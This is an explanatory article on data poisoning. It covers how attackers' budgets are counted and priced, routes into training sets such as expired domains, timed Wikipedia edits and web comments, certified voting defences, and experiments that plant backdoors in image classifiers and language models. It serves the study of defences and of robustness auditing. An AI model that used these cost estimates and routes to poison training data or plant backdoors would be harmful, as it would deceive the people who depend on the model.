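# Measuring robustness to data poisoning by the attacker's budget and the cost of controlling training data

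## What data poisoning is and how an attacker's budget is counted

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. To build a model, a developer collects a large set of examples, such as photographs, emails or web pages, called the training set, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the model until its outputs fit those examples. In many tasks each example has a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give, such as "stop sign" for a photograph or "spam" for an email. Someone who can change, add or remove some of the examples can therefore change how the model behaves without modifying the model directly.

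Large models are usually trained in two phases. Pretraining is the first and much larger run, on broad data that mostly has no human labels. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next token (a short word or part of a word) in documents from the web. Fine-tuning is a later, smaller run that adapts the model to a task, often using examples that paid annotators have written or labelled. Attackers can poison the data in either phase, but who can access it, and at what price, differs between the two.

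### Aims and powers

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Some attacks aim to make the model worse at everything. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an early example from 2008. Researchers fed a spam filter spam padded with long runs of words from ordinary correspondence, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to get a single chosen input, or a handful, wrong and everything else right.

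The remaining aim is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published case, from 2017, researchers pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any picture with the patch. Later work used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. Researchers measure how well a backdoor works by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and the clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

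Attackers also differ in what they can control. A dishonest annotator may control only the labels, and this kind of attack is called label flipping. In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies the inputs but somebody else labels them. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service, and antivirus software then labels it. Clean-label backdoors rest on a more realistic assumption, but Vassilev and colleagues observe that they typically need more poisoned samples. Other attackers control both inputs and labels. Some attackers can only insert new samples, while others can also alter or delete existing ones.

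These differences change the count a good deal, so a figure like "300 samples" means little unless the reader knows what the attacker can do. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, count insertions plus deletions, so altering an existing sample counts as two because it removes one sample and adds another. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their method guaranteed its predictions for at least half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions. For an attacker who can only flip labels, a variant that assumes the unlabelled images are trustworthy gave the same guarantee against over 300 flips.

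A budget also means little unless the attacker's aim is stated. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) notes that targeted attacks need less control over the training set than general damage does. For language models, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage directly, as the loss of quality on clean text. This loss grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share, and they had to use larger shares than studies of backdoors do. The effect of a given budget also depends on later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), an experiment on backdoors in models that act as agents, poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data left a trigger that still worked on 20% of prompts after the last training stage, given 32 tries at each prompt. At 0.01% and below, it worked on at most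 1.4%.

### Why a buyer would want a number

Someone who buys or commissions a model usually tests its clean accuracy before accepting it, but a competent backdoor barely changes clean accuracy. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, warn that typical evaluations can miss backdoors for this reason. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, use an exactly solvable model to show that the change in clean accuracy shrinks with the square of the poisoned fraction. If one sample in a thousand is poisoned, the change is on the order of one in a million, which is too small for any realistic test set to detect.

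Reading through the data is also impractical once it runs to millions of items. The buyer can still ask how much of the data an attacker would have had to control and what that control would have cost. Almost anyone with a grudge could mount an attack that costs a few hundred dollars, but fewer people could mount one that costs millions. Knowing the cost also helps a buyer, such as a defence ministry that buys labels from contractors, decide whether to spend on checking downloads against a trusted copy or on vetting annotators. Seddik and Seddik add that the cost of an audit depends on the attacker's budget. A moderate audit is enough if a backdoor with few poisoned samples requires a large and visible trigger.

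The poisoning budget is how much an attacker must control to succeed. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack security proofs of the kind cryptographers can sometimes give, and that most protections are supported only by experience. The budget therefore has to be worked out from experiments, proofs about special training methods, and price measurements, which do not all use the same unit.

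### Rate, count and money

If a training set has N samples and m of them are poisoned, the poison count is m and the poisoning rate is m/N. For text, N and m can count either documents or tokens, and the two rates can differ greatly. In one study of web comments, the poison averaged 37.5 words. A long page with one such comment underneath counts as one poisoned document, but very few of its tokens are poison.

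Money takes more explaining, because much of what an attacker plants never arrives. A crawler may skip the page, or a filter may throw it out. The inclusion probability p is the chance that an item planted upstream is still there in the final training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate it for comments on web pages by multiplying three measured shares. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 71.9% of the comments on those pages survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters that developers use to clean web data. The product is about 0.13%. An attacker who wants m items in the final set must then make about m/p attempts, which gives the data-supply cost:

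Cost ≈ F + c · m/p

Here c is the price of one attempted item, and F is a one-time cost that doesn't depend on the number of attempts, such as writing software or setting up accounts.

Suppose a developer trains an image classifier on 1,000,000 pictures, and 500 poisoned pictures are just enough for an attacker to plant a backdoor. The attacker's budget is 500 as a count and 0.05% as a rate. If each poisoned picture costs 2 dollars to submit, all of them get through (p = 1) and there is no fixed cost, the budget in money is 1,000 dollars. If filtering instead removes half of the poisoned pictures, the attacker must submit 1,000 and spend 2,000 dollars, although the count and the rate in the final training set stay the same.

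If the developer collects ten times as much data, the effect on the attacker's cost depends on whether the attack worked because poison made up 0.05% of the data or because there were 500 pieces of it.

| Case | Training images | Poisoned images needed | Rate | Bill at 2 dollars each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% | 1,000 dollars |
| Ten times larger, rate decides | 10,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.05% | 10,000 dollars |
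| Ten times larger, count decides | 10,000,000 | 500 | 0.005% | 1,000 dollars |

If an attack's success depends on the poisoning rate, a developer who scrapes more of the web makes the attacker pay more. If it depends on the count of poisoned examples, extra data gives no protection and probably makes things worse, since a bigger collection draws on more places where an attacker can insert something. The requirement could also fall between these two cases. If the number needed grew with the square root of the data, for example, the larger set would take about 1,580 images and 3,160 dollars. The answer may also depend on the attacker's aim. Halder and colleagues describe general damage as a function of the rate, while Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant one kind of backdoor in language models of very different sizes.

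None of the three units measures how conspicuous the poison is, and an attacker can use less poison by making it more conspicuous, or the reverse. Seddik and Seddik call the smallest trigger strength that works at each poisoned fraction the attacker's "budget curve". Cutting the poisoned fraction by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times stronger if the model only fits weights to fixed features, but only about 3.2 times stronger, by their formula, if the model learns its own features, as modern networks do. An auditor who relied on the fixed-feature theory would underestimate how well a small, faint attack can work.

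### The routes into a training set

The terms in the cost formula take different values depending on how the developer gets the data. Five supply routes matter here.

- A list of web addresses: the publisher of a data set such as LAION-400M, some 400 million captioned pictures, hands out addresses and captions, and each user later downloads the pictures from whoever owns the sites by then.
- A periodic snapshot: Wikipedia releases copies of itself on a known schedule, and a malicious edit made just before the copying stays in that copy even if volunteers undo it minutes later.
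- An open crawl: Common Crawl regularly copies a large part of the web for anyone to use, so text that an attacker posts on other people's pages may end up in it.
- Paid labelling: annotators write or label the examples, and an attacker could be one of them or could bribe one.
- A pretrained model: the developer fine-tunes a model that somebody else trained, on data the developer may never see.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) report that, through the address-list route, 60 dollars spent on expired web domains would have given them control of 0.01% of LAION-400M. For the snapshot route, they estimate that about 6.5% of well-timed Wikipedia edits would be included. The rate for web comments is 0.13%, so an attacker who wants to land 500 items would need roughly 7,700 edits or 385,000 comments. A low p does not by itself make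 an attack expensive, because the comments could still be cheaper if software posts them for a tiny fraction of a cent each while every edit takes a person some minutes.

The formula is rough because it treats c as constant and gives only an average. In practice c rises, since a sensible attacker buys the cheapest items first. Carlini and colleagues ranked expired domains by the number of pictures per dollar, so each further share of the data costs more than the last. And because m/p attempts yield m items only on average, the attacker falls short about half the time. For 500 items this hardly matters if each attempt succeeds or fails independently, because about a tenth more attempts would make a shortfall unlikely. But the attempts may well not be independent, because poisoned items tend to resemble one another and a filter that catches one may catch them all.

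The formula does not work for a pretrained model. Whoever trained the model controlled the whole training set, and possibly the algorithm too, so there is no meaningful m to count. Cinà and colleagues point out that such an attacker is instead constrained by the need for the model to still score well when the customer tests it. The attacker's resources go into producing a good model and persuading people to use it.

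### Budgets that suffice and budgets that provably do not

All of these figures are attempts to estimate M, the smallest number of poisoned samples that the best possible attacker with given powers would need to reach a given aim against a given training procedure. Nobody observes M directly, but a successful attack puts an upper bound on it. If researchers plant 500 samples and the attack works, M is at most 500. It may be far lower, since a cleverer attacker might have needed only 50.

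A lower bound on M requires a proof, called a certificate, that a given prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of training samples are poisoned. Levine and Feizi describe a certificate as a "lower bound" on the distortion an attacker needs. If a certificate for a test image covers nine insertions, M for that image is at least ten, no matter what attacks are invented later.

A failed attack gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on M. If an attack with 100 samples fails, 100 may be too few, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong 100. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) cites the possibility of stronger future attacks as one reason to seek proofs. For a fixed training procedure, new attacks can only lower the known upper bound on M, and new proofs can only raise the known lower bound.

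Ideally, both bounds would concern the same system and lie close together. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) comes close to this. Its attack steers training towards a chosen target classifier, and the same run computes a lower bound on the number of poisoning points any attacker would need to reach that classifier. However, *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that an attacker seldom needs one exact classifier. Many classifiers would produce the desired mistake, and one of them may take fewer poisoning points to reach, so the lower bound for the chosen target does not carry over to the attacker's real goal.

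A similar mistake is easy to make with certificates. The guarantee of nine insertions on CIFAR-10 holds for a method that trains many small classifiers on separate portions of the data and takes a majority vote of their predictions. It doesn't apply to an ordinary network trained on all the data at once, which is what most attack experiments target. Combining the lower bound from one with the upper bound from the other therefore doesn't bracket M for either.

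The asymmetry between upper and lower bounds is worse when the budget is counted in money. An upper bound on the number of poisoned images gives an upper bound on cost: if 500 images suffice and somebody can place them at 2 dollars each, the attack costs at most 1,000 dollars. But proving that 499 images can never be enough shows that the attack costs at least 1,000 dollars only if no route into the data costs less than 2 dollars per image, which a theorem about learning algorithms cannot establish.

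## Proofs of how much poisoned data a learner can withstand

Mathematicians studied corrupted data long before anyone trained a neural network, starting with averages. Suppose nine annotators count the vehicles in a satellite image and report 11, 12, 12, 13, 13, 13, 14, 14 and 15. The mean is 13, and so is the median, the middle value once the numbers are in order. If the last annotator dishonestly reports 9,015 instead of 15, the mean jumps to 1,013 but the median stays at 13. Four dishonest annotators can't push the median outside the range of the honest answers, but five can move it to any value.

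Statisticians call this threshold the breakdown point, the smallest share of the values that an attacker must replace to drive an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. Replacing one value is enough for the mean, however many values there are, whereas the median withstands any share below half. No sensible estimator does better than the median, because once half the values are fake, nobody can tell which half is real. So even for averages, whether the attacker's budget is a count or a rate depends on the procedure.

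Classifiers need a different measure because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Theorists ask for the lowest error rate a learner can guarantee when an attacker controls a given share of the training examples.

### Malicious errors and the limit on accuracy

Leslie Valiant added maliciously corrupted data to the mathematical theory of learning from examples in 1985. In his malicious-error model, a learner (any procedure that turns training examples into a classifier) requests examples one at a time. Each request has a fixed probability r of reaching an adversary, who may return any example with any label. The other requests return genuine examples, so r is in effect the poisoning rate. The adversary knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power.

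Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), proved that no learner can guarantee an error below e in this model unless

r < e/(1 + e)

For an error of 1%, the poisoning rate must stay below 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99%, and for an error of 10%, below about 9.1%. More data and faster computers don't raise this limit, which applies to nearly every family of classification rules.

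The proof creates a tie between two rules. Suppose a spam filter must choose between rules that agree on all mail except one type of newsletter, which makes up a share e = 1% of honest messages. One rule labels the newsletter spam and the other labels it legitimate, and the attacker always submits it with the wrong label. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) explains that the two labels become equally common when the honest copies, a share (1 − r)e of the data, match the poisoned copies, a share r. Solving (1 − r)e = r gives r = e/(1 + e). The training set then looks the same whichever rule is true, so the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess misclassifies 1% of honest messages. The tie requires about 9,900 poisoned messages in a training set of one million, and about 99,000 in a set of ten million.

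A learner can halve its error under either rule by classifying the contested newsletter with a coin toss. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that this improvement is possible in general. With a poisoning rate r, the best classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input has an error of about r/(1 − r), and a classifier that may randomise can reach half of that. At r = 1%, the errors are about 1.01% and 0.51%. Randomising is needed only when single inputs make up a noticeable share of the data, as the newsletter does. Otherwise, a fixed classifier can reach about the same error.

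An attacker who sees the whole clean data set and chooses which examples to overwrite is more dangerous, because each change can also remove an honest example that contradicts the poison. Blanc shows that the best achievable error against this attacker is 2r for fixed classifiers and 1.5r for randomised ones. The error falls to r if the learner knows how the unlabelled inputs are distributed, which it can estimate from a large enough sample of trustworthy unlabelled inputs.

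These limits are so tight because the errors are malicious. Kearns and Li note that if annotators instead flip labels at random on ordinary examples, an efficient learner for some useful families of rules can tolerate any error rate below one half, since random errors average out. They also found that a learner tolerates fewer malicious errors when it sees examples of only one class. In that case, for rules of the form "all of these attributes must be present", chosen from 101 yes-or-no attributes, the tolerable malicious rate for 1% error drops below 0.01%.

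Finding the rule that best fits a corrupted data set can take impractically long, so Kearns and Li also gave a generic efficient method. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) puts the poisoning rate it tolerates at roughly log(n)/n, where n is the number of clean examples that the original learner needs. For n = 1,000, that is about 0.7%. At this rate, about one in every thousand random batches of 1,000 examples contains no poison, so a learner that tries enough batches will probably find a clean one.

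These results all concern average error, which hardly matters to an attacker who wants a backdoor. In the newsletter example, the attacker needs 9,900 copies only because honest mail contains about 9,900 with the opposite label. If a trigger never occurs in honest data, the attacker has no honest examples to outnumber, so the same argument guarantees only that the attack needs at least one poisoned sample.

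### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The budget needed to attack a single input should depend on how hard that input is to learn. Let n be the number of clean samples that the most data-efficient learner needs to classify the input correctly with some fixed probability. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that with a training set of N samples, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to an unspecified constant factor. If N is one million and n is 10,000, the conjectured limit is on the order of 100 poisoned samples.

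Intuitively, a learner that needs 10,000 samples to learn the task can't rely on getting a clean draw, because a random draw of that size from this poisoned set contains, on average, one of the 100 poisoned samples.

In a toy task with k classes of object, each class has its own label. The learner can already tell the classes apart and only has to learn which label belongs to which class. It needs on the order of k samples, because to label a class correctly it must have seen either that class or nearly all the others. If k = 100 and N = 100,000, each class appears 1,000 times. An attacker who wants cats called dogs labels half of the cats "dog" and half of the dogs "cat". Both labels now fit cats equally well, so a learner with no built-in preference between label names will be right at most half the time. The attacker has relabelled 1,000 images, which is N/k.

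Wang and colleagues proved the inverse relation for this task and for two others, one in which every input has an unrelated label, so the learner can only memorise, and one in which each class forms a round Gaussian cloud of points. They also give a more general reason to expect it. Suppose two states of the world imply different correct answers for an input, and their data distributions differ by a share d. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/d clean samples to tell the two apart, and an attacker needs to change about dN samples to make one look like the other. The formula remains a conjecture outside the proved cases, and the proofs do not cover learners that favour a particular answer regardless of the data.

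The conjecture also assumes a powerful attacker, who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove samples as well as insert them. Someone who posts comments on other people's web pages cannot remove samples. How much this limits an attacker depends on the task. In the cats-and-dogs example, an attacker who can only insert samples could add 1,000 mislabelled cats and 1,000 mislabelled dogs. That is 2,000 changes, the same as relabelling 1,000 images if each relabelling counts as one removal and one insertion. But where the correct answer depends on a few clean samples, deleting them may take far fewer changes than inserting enough poisoned samples to outweigh them.

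Under the formula, the lethal dose is a fixed fraction of the data set, since 1/n doesn't change as the data set grows. However, N/n is an upper limit on what the best defence could tolerate, and an undefended model may fail with far fewer poisoned samples. The nearly constant poison counts that Souly and colleagues found in language models therefore don't contradict the conjecture.

*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) studies an attacker who knows which test input to spoil. It proves that a suitable learner can still succeed, and can certify its predictions, if the number of poisoned samples grows more slowly than the training set size N. If the number grows in proportion to N, the attacker may be able to push the expected error on that input towards 100%. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) stresses that the positive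 result depends on the poisoned share shrinking towards zero.

The two results fit together, because any budget that grows more slowly than N eventually drops below N/n, though this can require a very large data set. Suppose the attacker controls √N samples and n is 10,000. At N = 1,000,000 the attacker has 1,000 samples, ten times the lethal dose of 100. The attacker's budget equals the lethal dose only when N reaches 100 million. A developer with one particular data set therefore learns little from the theorem about growth and a good deal more from the value of n.

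An input is even easier to target if a model trained on clean data would already get it wrong with noticeable probability. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that an attacker can then force the mistake by replacing roughly √N of the N training samples, up to logarithmic factors. Training sets vary by about that much by chance, so the attacker only has to make the data resemble an unlucky random sample.

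### Certificates from a majority vote

The limits so far are conditions under which a defence must fail. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation is the best-known method for certifying that a neural network's prediction will hold, and it has three steps.

1. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns each sample into a number, assigns every training sample to one of k parts. The number depends only on the sample itself, so adding poison elsewhere can't move honest samples between parts.
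2. The developer trains k separate models, one on each part. Training must be repeatable, so the developer sorts the samples and fixes the random seeds.
3. For each new input, all k models vote, and the class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

Inserting or removing a sample changes only one part and therefore only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between their vote counts by two. The prediction therefore cannot change if the number of samples inserted or removed is at most half the gap.

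If 1,000 models vote on a photograph, 620 might predict "truck" and 250 "bus", with the rest split among other classes. The gap is 370 votes, so 185 insertions or removals that each switched one vote from "truck" to "bus" would leave the two tied at 435. Ties go to the class with the lower number. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to survive 185 insertions or removals if "truck" has the lower number, and 184 if "bus" does. Replacing a sample counts as two changes, so the same vote withstands only 92 replacements.

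The guarantee holds whether the developer starts from the clean data or the poisoned data, which matters because a developer usually has a data set that may already contain poison. If the received data set gives a gap of 370, any data set within 185 changes of it gives the same answer, including the unknown clean one if the attacker made no more than 185 changes. The guarantee also extends to backdoors, but Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the trigger must not fool models trained on unpoisoned data.

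With k models, the largest possible certificate is k/2. A larger guarantee requires splitting the data into more parts, which leaves each model less data to learn from. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). Each budget is the largest for which at least half of the test images are certified. The label-flip rows use the variant that assumes the unlabelled images are not poisoned.

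| Data set (training images) | Changes covered | Parts | Certified budget | Share of training set | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000) | insertions, removals | 1,200 | 448 | 0.75% | 95.85% |
| MNIST | insertions, removals | 3,000 | 509 | 0.85% | 93.36% |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | insertions, removals | 50 | 9 | 0.018% | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | insertions, removals | 250 | 5 | 0.010% | 55.65% |
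| GTSRB (39,209) | insertions, removals | 50 | 20 | 0.051% | 89.20% |
| GTSRB | insertions, removals | 100 | 4 | 0.010% | 55.90% |
| MNIST | label flips | 3,000 | 645 | 1.08% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | label flips | 1,000 | 392 | 0.78% | 89.02% |
| GTSRB | label flips | 400 | 176 | 0.45% | 95.80% |

Digits are easy enough to classify that the vote can be accurate even when each model trains on only 20 images. With MNIST split into 3,000 parts, each model is right only about half the time, yet the vote is right on 93% of images. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, which are much harder, the nine-change guarantee lowers accuracy from over 90% for an ordinary network trained on all the data to 70% for the vote among 50 models. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* reports that, with the same method, 63% of test images are both correct and safe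 against three changes, 46% against ten and 19% against twenty.

Each certificate also assumes that the attacker uses the whole budget against a single image. An attacker who can make ten changes to the training data may be able to make either of two predictions wrong, but not both, because each needs different poison. Neither prediction then has a certificate for ten changes, although overall accuracy would fall by less than the missing certificates suggest.

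The certificates against label flips are far larger because the variant can learn what images look like from the entire unlabelled collection. The labels in each part are then needed only to name groups that the model can already distinguish. Levine and Feizi also divide the images by their position in a sorted list that ignores labels, so a flip affects one part instead of two. The best earlier method, by Rosenfeld and colleagues, guaranteed half of the CIFAR-10 images against 175 flips. In telling the digit 1 from the digit 7, a specialised version kept 95.5% of test images correct against any 5,952 flips in 13,007 labels, which is nearly 46% of the labels and close to the breakdown point of the median. These guarantees assume that the images have not been tampered with, so they would apply to a bribed annotator but not to a supplier who can also choose the images.

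### Getting more from the vote, and what it costs

Finite Aggregation, a later method by Wang, Levine and Feizi, tightens the certificate without changing how much data each model is trained on. It cuts the training set into k × d pieces and copies each piece into the training sets of d different models, so that k × d models vote. A poisoned sample now reaches d models instead of one, but each model's vote carries only 1/d of its former weight. The developer can also look up how each group of d models voted. If some of them already voted for the runner-up, the poisoned sample can switch fewer votes to it, and the certificate can account for this.

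With d = 32, the share of CIFAR-10 test images that were classified correctly and safe against ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. On MNIST, the share safe against 300 changes rose from 77.1% to 80.2%. Clean accuracy stayed about the same, but the developer had to train 32 times as many models, which is a lot of extra training for a gain of three or four percentage points.

If the Lethal Dose Conjecture holds, better voting can raise the certified budget only by a constant factor. If a usable model needs at least n training samples, a data set of N samples can be split into N/n parts, and the vote can certify up to some fraction of N/n changes. That matches the conjectured ceiling apart from the constant, so further gains have to come from reducing n. Wang and colleagues trained the models on automatically altered copies of the images, a common way to learn more from fewer examples, which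 let them use more parts at the same accuracy. This roughly doubled the certified budget on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs. The improvement is real, but doubling a budget of nine images still gives only about 18 in 50,000.

The approach works less well on harder tasks. Wang and Feizi tried it on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A single model was right 52.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.9% with three parts and 18.3% with sixteen. Sixteen parts can never certify more than eight changes. At the earlier illustrative price of 2 dollars per poisoned picture, such a certificate would rule out attacks costing up to 16 dollars, but accuracy would be about two thirds lower than a single model's. The chance that the correct class was among the top 100 guesses fell less, from 97% to 83%.

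Because each model learned from less data, Wang and Feizi made the models narrower, and training all sixteen took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single large one. Classifying the 50,000 validation pictures in batches of 128 took the sixteen models 119 seconds, compared with 15 for the single model. To choose the number of parts, they suggest dividing the size of the data set by the number of samples a model needs for acceptable accuracy. This is N/n again, and a developer can estimate it by training a single small model.

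Voting can also withstand much more poison than its certificate guarantees. Wang and Feizi pasted a 16-by-16 black square onto 32 training pictures and relabelled them. The backdoor worked on 70% of triggered pictures with a single model and on 23% with a vote over sixteen parts of the data. With 128 poisoned pictures, it worked on 95% and 84%, so voting had lost most of its advantage. A one-pixel trigger needed far more poison. With 1,281 poisoned pictures, it worked 67% of the time on the single model and 0.4% of the time on the vote. The likely reason is that a model needs several poisoned samples to learn a trigger, and splitting the data leaves too few in each part. But these were simple attacks, not designed to exploit the voting scheme, and a better attacker might need less poison.

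### Guarantees for filtering and for ordinary training

Many developers would rather throw out suspicious samples and train one model on the rest. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) derived an approximate upper bound on the damage an attacker can do to such a defence, together with an attack that often came close to the bound. Some data sets held up well under a simple filter, but on film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data could raise the test error from 12% to 23%. Levine and Feizi distinguish this kind of certificate from their own because it limits only the average error, assuming that clean training data and test data come from the same distribution, and guarantees nothing about any single prediction.

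The bound is also specific to the filter. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* tested several common filters, including ones that reject samples far from their neighbours or samples that the model fits badly. Its attacks placed poisoned points close together, so that each had near neighbours, and searched for the most damaging points that would still pass. With 3% poison, the error rose from 3% to 24% on a spam data set and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. Earlier attacks, designed without the filters in mind, had failed against them, so a developer who tested only with those attacks would have greatly overestimated the filters.

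Ideally, one calculation would find the strongest possible attack on a model trained in the ordinary way and prove that no attack could do more damage. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, February 2026) shows how to do this for very small problems. It expresses the attacker's choices, every step of training and the final test as one large optimisation problem with both continuous and yes-or-no variables. Each feasible solution the solver finds is a working attack, and each bound it proves limits what any attack could achieve. When the best attack found reaches the bound, the worst case is known exactly.

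The search grows very quickly with the number of samples the attacker may change. The models were linear, and the data sets held between 80 and 320 training samples. On a synthetic set of 100 points, the solver could establish the exact worst case within an hour only for five label flips or fewer. With more flips, its bounds were still valid but not tight. Faster approximate methods, which bound each training step separately, certified an accuracy of 0% on the same problems.

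The guarantee also assumes one fixed random starting point and one fixed order of the training samples, both known to the attacker, so a developer who retrains with a different seed needs a new certificate. Such proofs are far from feasible for large networks for now, so a buyer couldn't demand one for a model of useful size. They are more immediately useful for checking, on small cases, how far the estimates from attacks and certificates that require less computation are from the true robustness.

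### How a stronger trigger replaces poisoned samples

The budget curve of Seddik and Seddik, published in September 2026, is also based on proofs. It gives the trigger strength an attacker needs at each poisoning rate r. In their model, the clean data form two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction r of one class, shifts those points by a distance s in a fixed direction, and gives them the other label. The shift is the trigger, and s is its strength.

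In a model that only fits weights to fixed features, the poison tilts the weights towards the trigger direction by an amount proportional to r × s. The trigger also shifts a test input by s, so the total push towards the wrong class is proportional to r × s². To keep that push constant as r falls, s must grow as r^(−1/2).

A model that learns its own features can respond to poison in another way. Seddik and Seddik represent such a model by a single neuron that adds the square of one learned feature to the weighted sum. The squared term is useless on clean data, so training leaves its coefficient at zero. Poisoned data makes the coefficient proportional to r × s². On a triggered input, the squared feature contributes another factor of s², so the push is proportional to r × s⁴. To keep the push constant as r shrinks, s need only grow as r^(−1/4).

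| Poisoning rate | Trigger strength, fixed features | Trigger strength, learned features |
|---|---|---|
| starting rate | 1 | 1 |
| 100 times lower | 10 | about 3.2 |
| 10,000 times lower | 100 | 10 |

Feature learning makes the attack easier but doesn't raise its maximum success rate. Some triggered inputs are still classified correctly however strong the trigger is, because ordinary variation within their class puts them too far on the correct side of the decision boundary. If the classes are far enough apart for 93% clean accuracy, the formula gives a maximum success rate of about 98.5% at very low poisoning rates, with or without feature learning.

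In experiments on synthetic data and on three pairs of image classes, the fitted slopes were near −1/2 and −1/4, matching the theory's exponents. With 1% of one class of digits poisoned and a trigger of strength 1, the attack worked 97% of the time on the model with the squared feature and 15% of the time on the linear one. Most of these tests were weak checks of the theory, though. Seddik and Seddik trained the models on points drawn from Gaussian distributions fitted to the images, which is the kind of data the theory assumes, and the poisoning rates ranged from 1% to 36%, well above the rates that matter for web-scale training. They also trained a network on the same benchmarks and again found that feature learning lowered the required trigger strength.

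The model's simplifications limit how widely the curve applies. A single neuron stands in for a whole network, and the main theorem for feature learning assumes that this neuron is aligned exactly with the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik let training choose the neuron's direction, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it contains rates but no counts. They present it as a possible mechanism for the near-constant counts in language models, and it partly explains them. If the number of poisoned samples stays fixed while the data set grows 10,000-fold, the rate falls by the same factor, and the trigger has to become 10 times stronger instead of 100 times. With a truly constant count at a fixed trigger strength, the trigger would not have to become stronger at all.

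## Experiments on classifiers and preference labels

In a controlled poisoning experiment, researchers play both the attacker and the developer. They take a public data set, add or alter a chosen number of samples, train a model on the result and count how often the model does what they wanted. Since they own the data, every poisoned sample gets into the training set and costs nothing to place, so p is one and c is zero in the cost formula. A successful attack therefore doesn't show whether anyone could have got the poison into a real training set, or at what price.

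### From a tenth of the data to three pictures in three million

The first published backdoor attack poisoned a large share of the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) assumed that the attacker is a contractor who trains a model for a customer and so controls the images, labels and training settings. On MNIST, their attack worked when triggered digits made up 10% of the training set, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They then poisoned a set of 8,612 pictures containing US traffic signs, using a mark the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detectors classified 90% to 94% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their accuracy on clean images was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a detector trained on clean data. They also retrained the last layers of a similar poisoned model on Swedish signs, as a customer might. Part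 of the backdoor survived, with accuracy at 75% on clean signs and 62% on triggered ones.

In later experiments, the attacker had less power and still needed far less poison. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack on face recognition that used no knowledge of the model or the rest of its training data. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that left all labels correct and targeted a single test picture, although the attacker knew the model. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) covers attacks on models that learn from captioned web pictures, where the attacker supplies both picture and caption.

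| Experiment | Training data | Aim | Poisoned samples | Rate | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | about 600,000 face images | pass one person off as another | 5 | 0.0008% | 100% | 97.5–97.9% (97.8% unpoisoned) |
| Chen and colleagues | same | backdoor, a pair of glasses | 57 | 0.01% | about 90% | 97.5–98.0% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | 1,801 dogs and fish, last layer only | one test picture | 1 | 0.06% | 100% | 0.2 points lower on average |
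| Shafahi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, all layers | one test picture | 50 | 0.1% | up to 60% | no noticeable loss |
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million captioned pictures | one test picture | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% | no significant loss |
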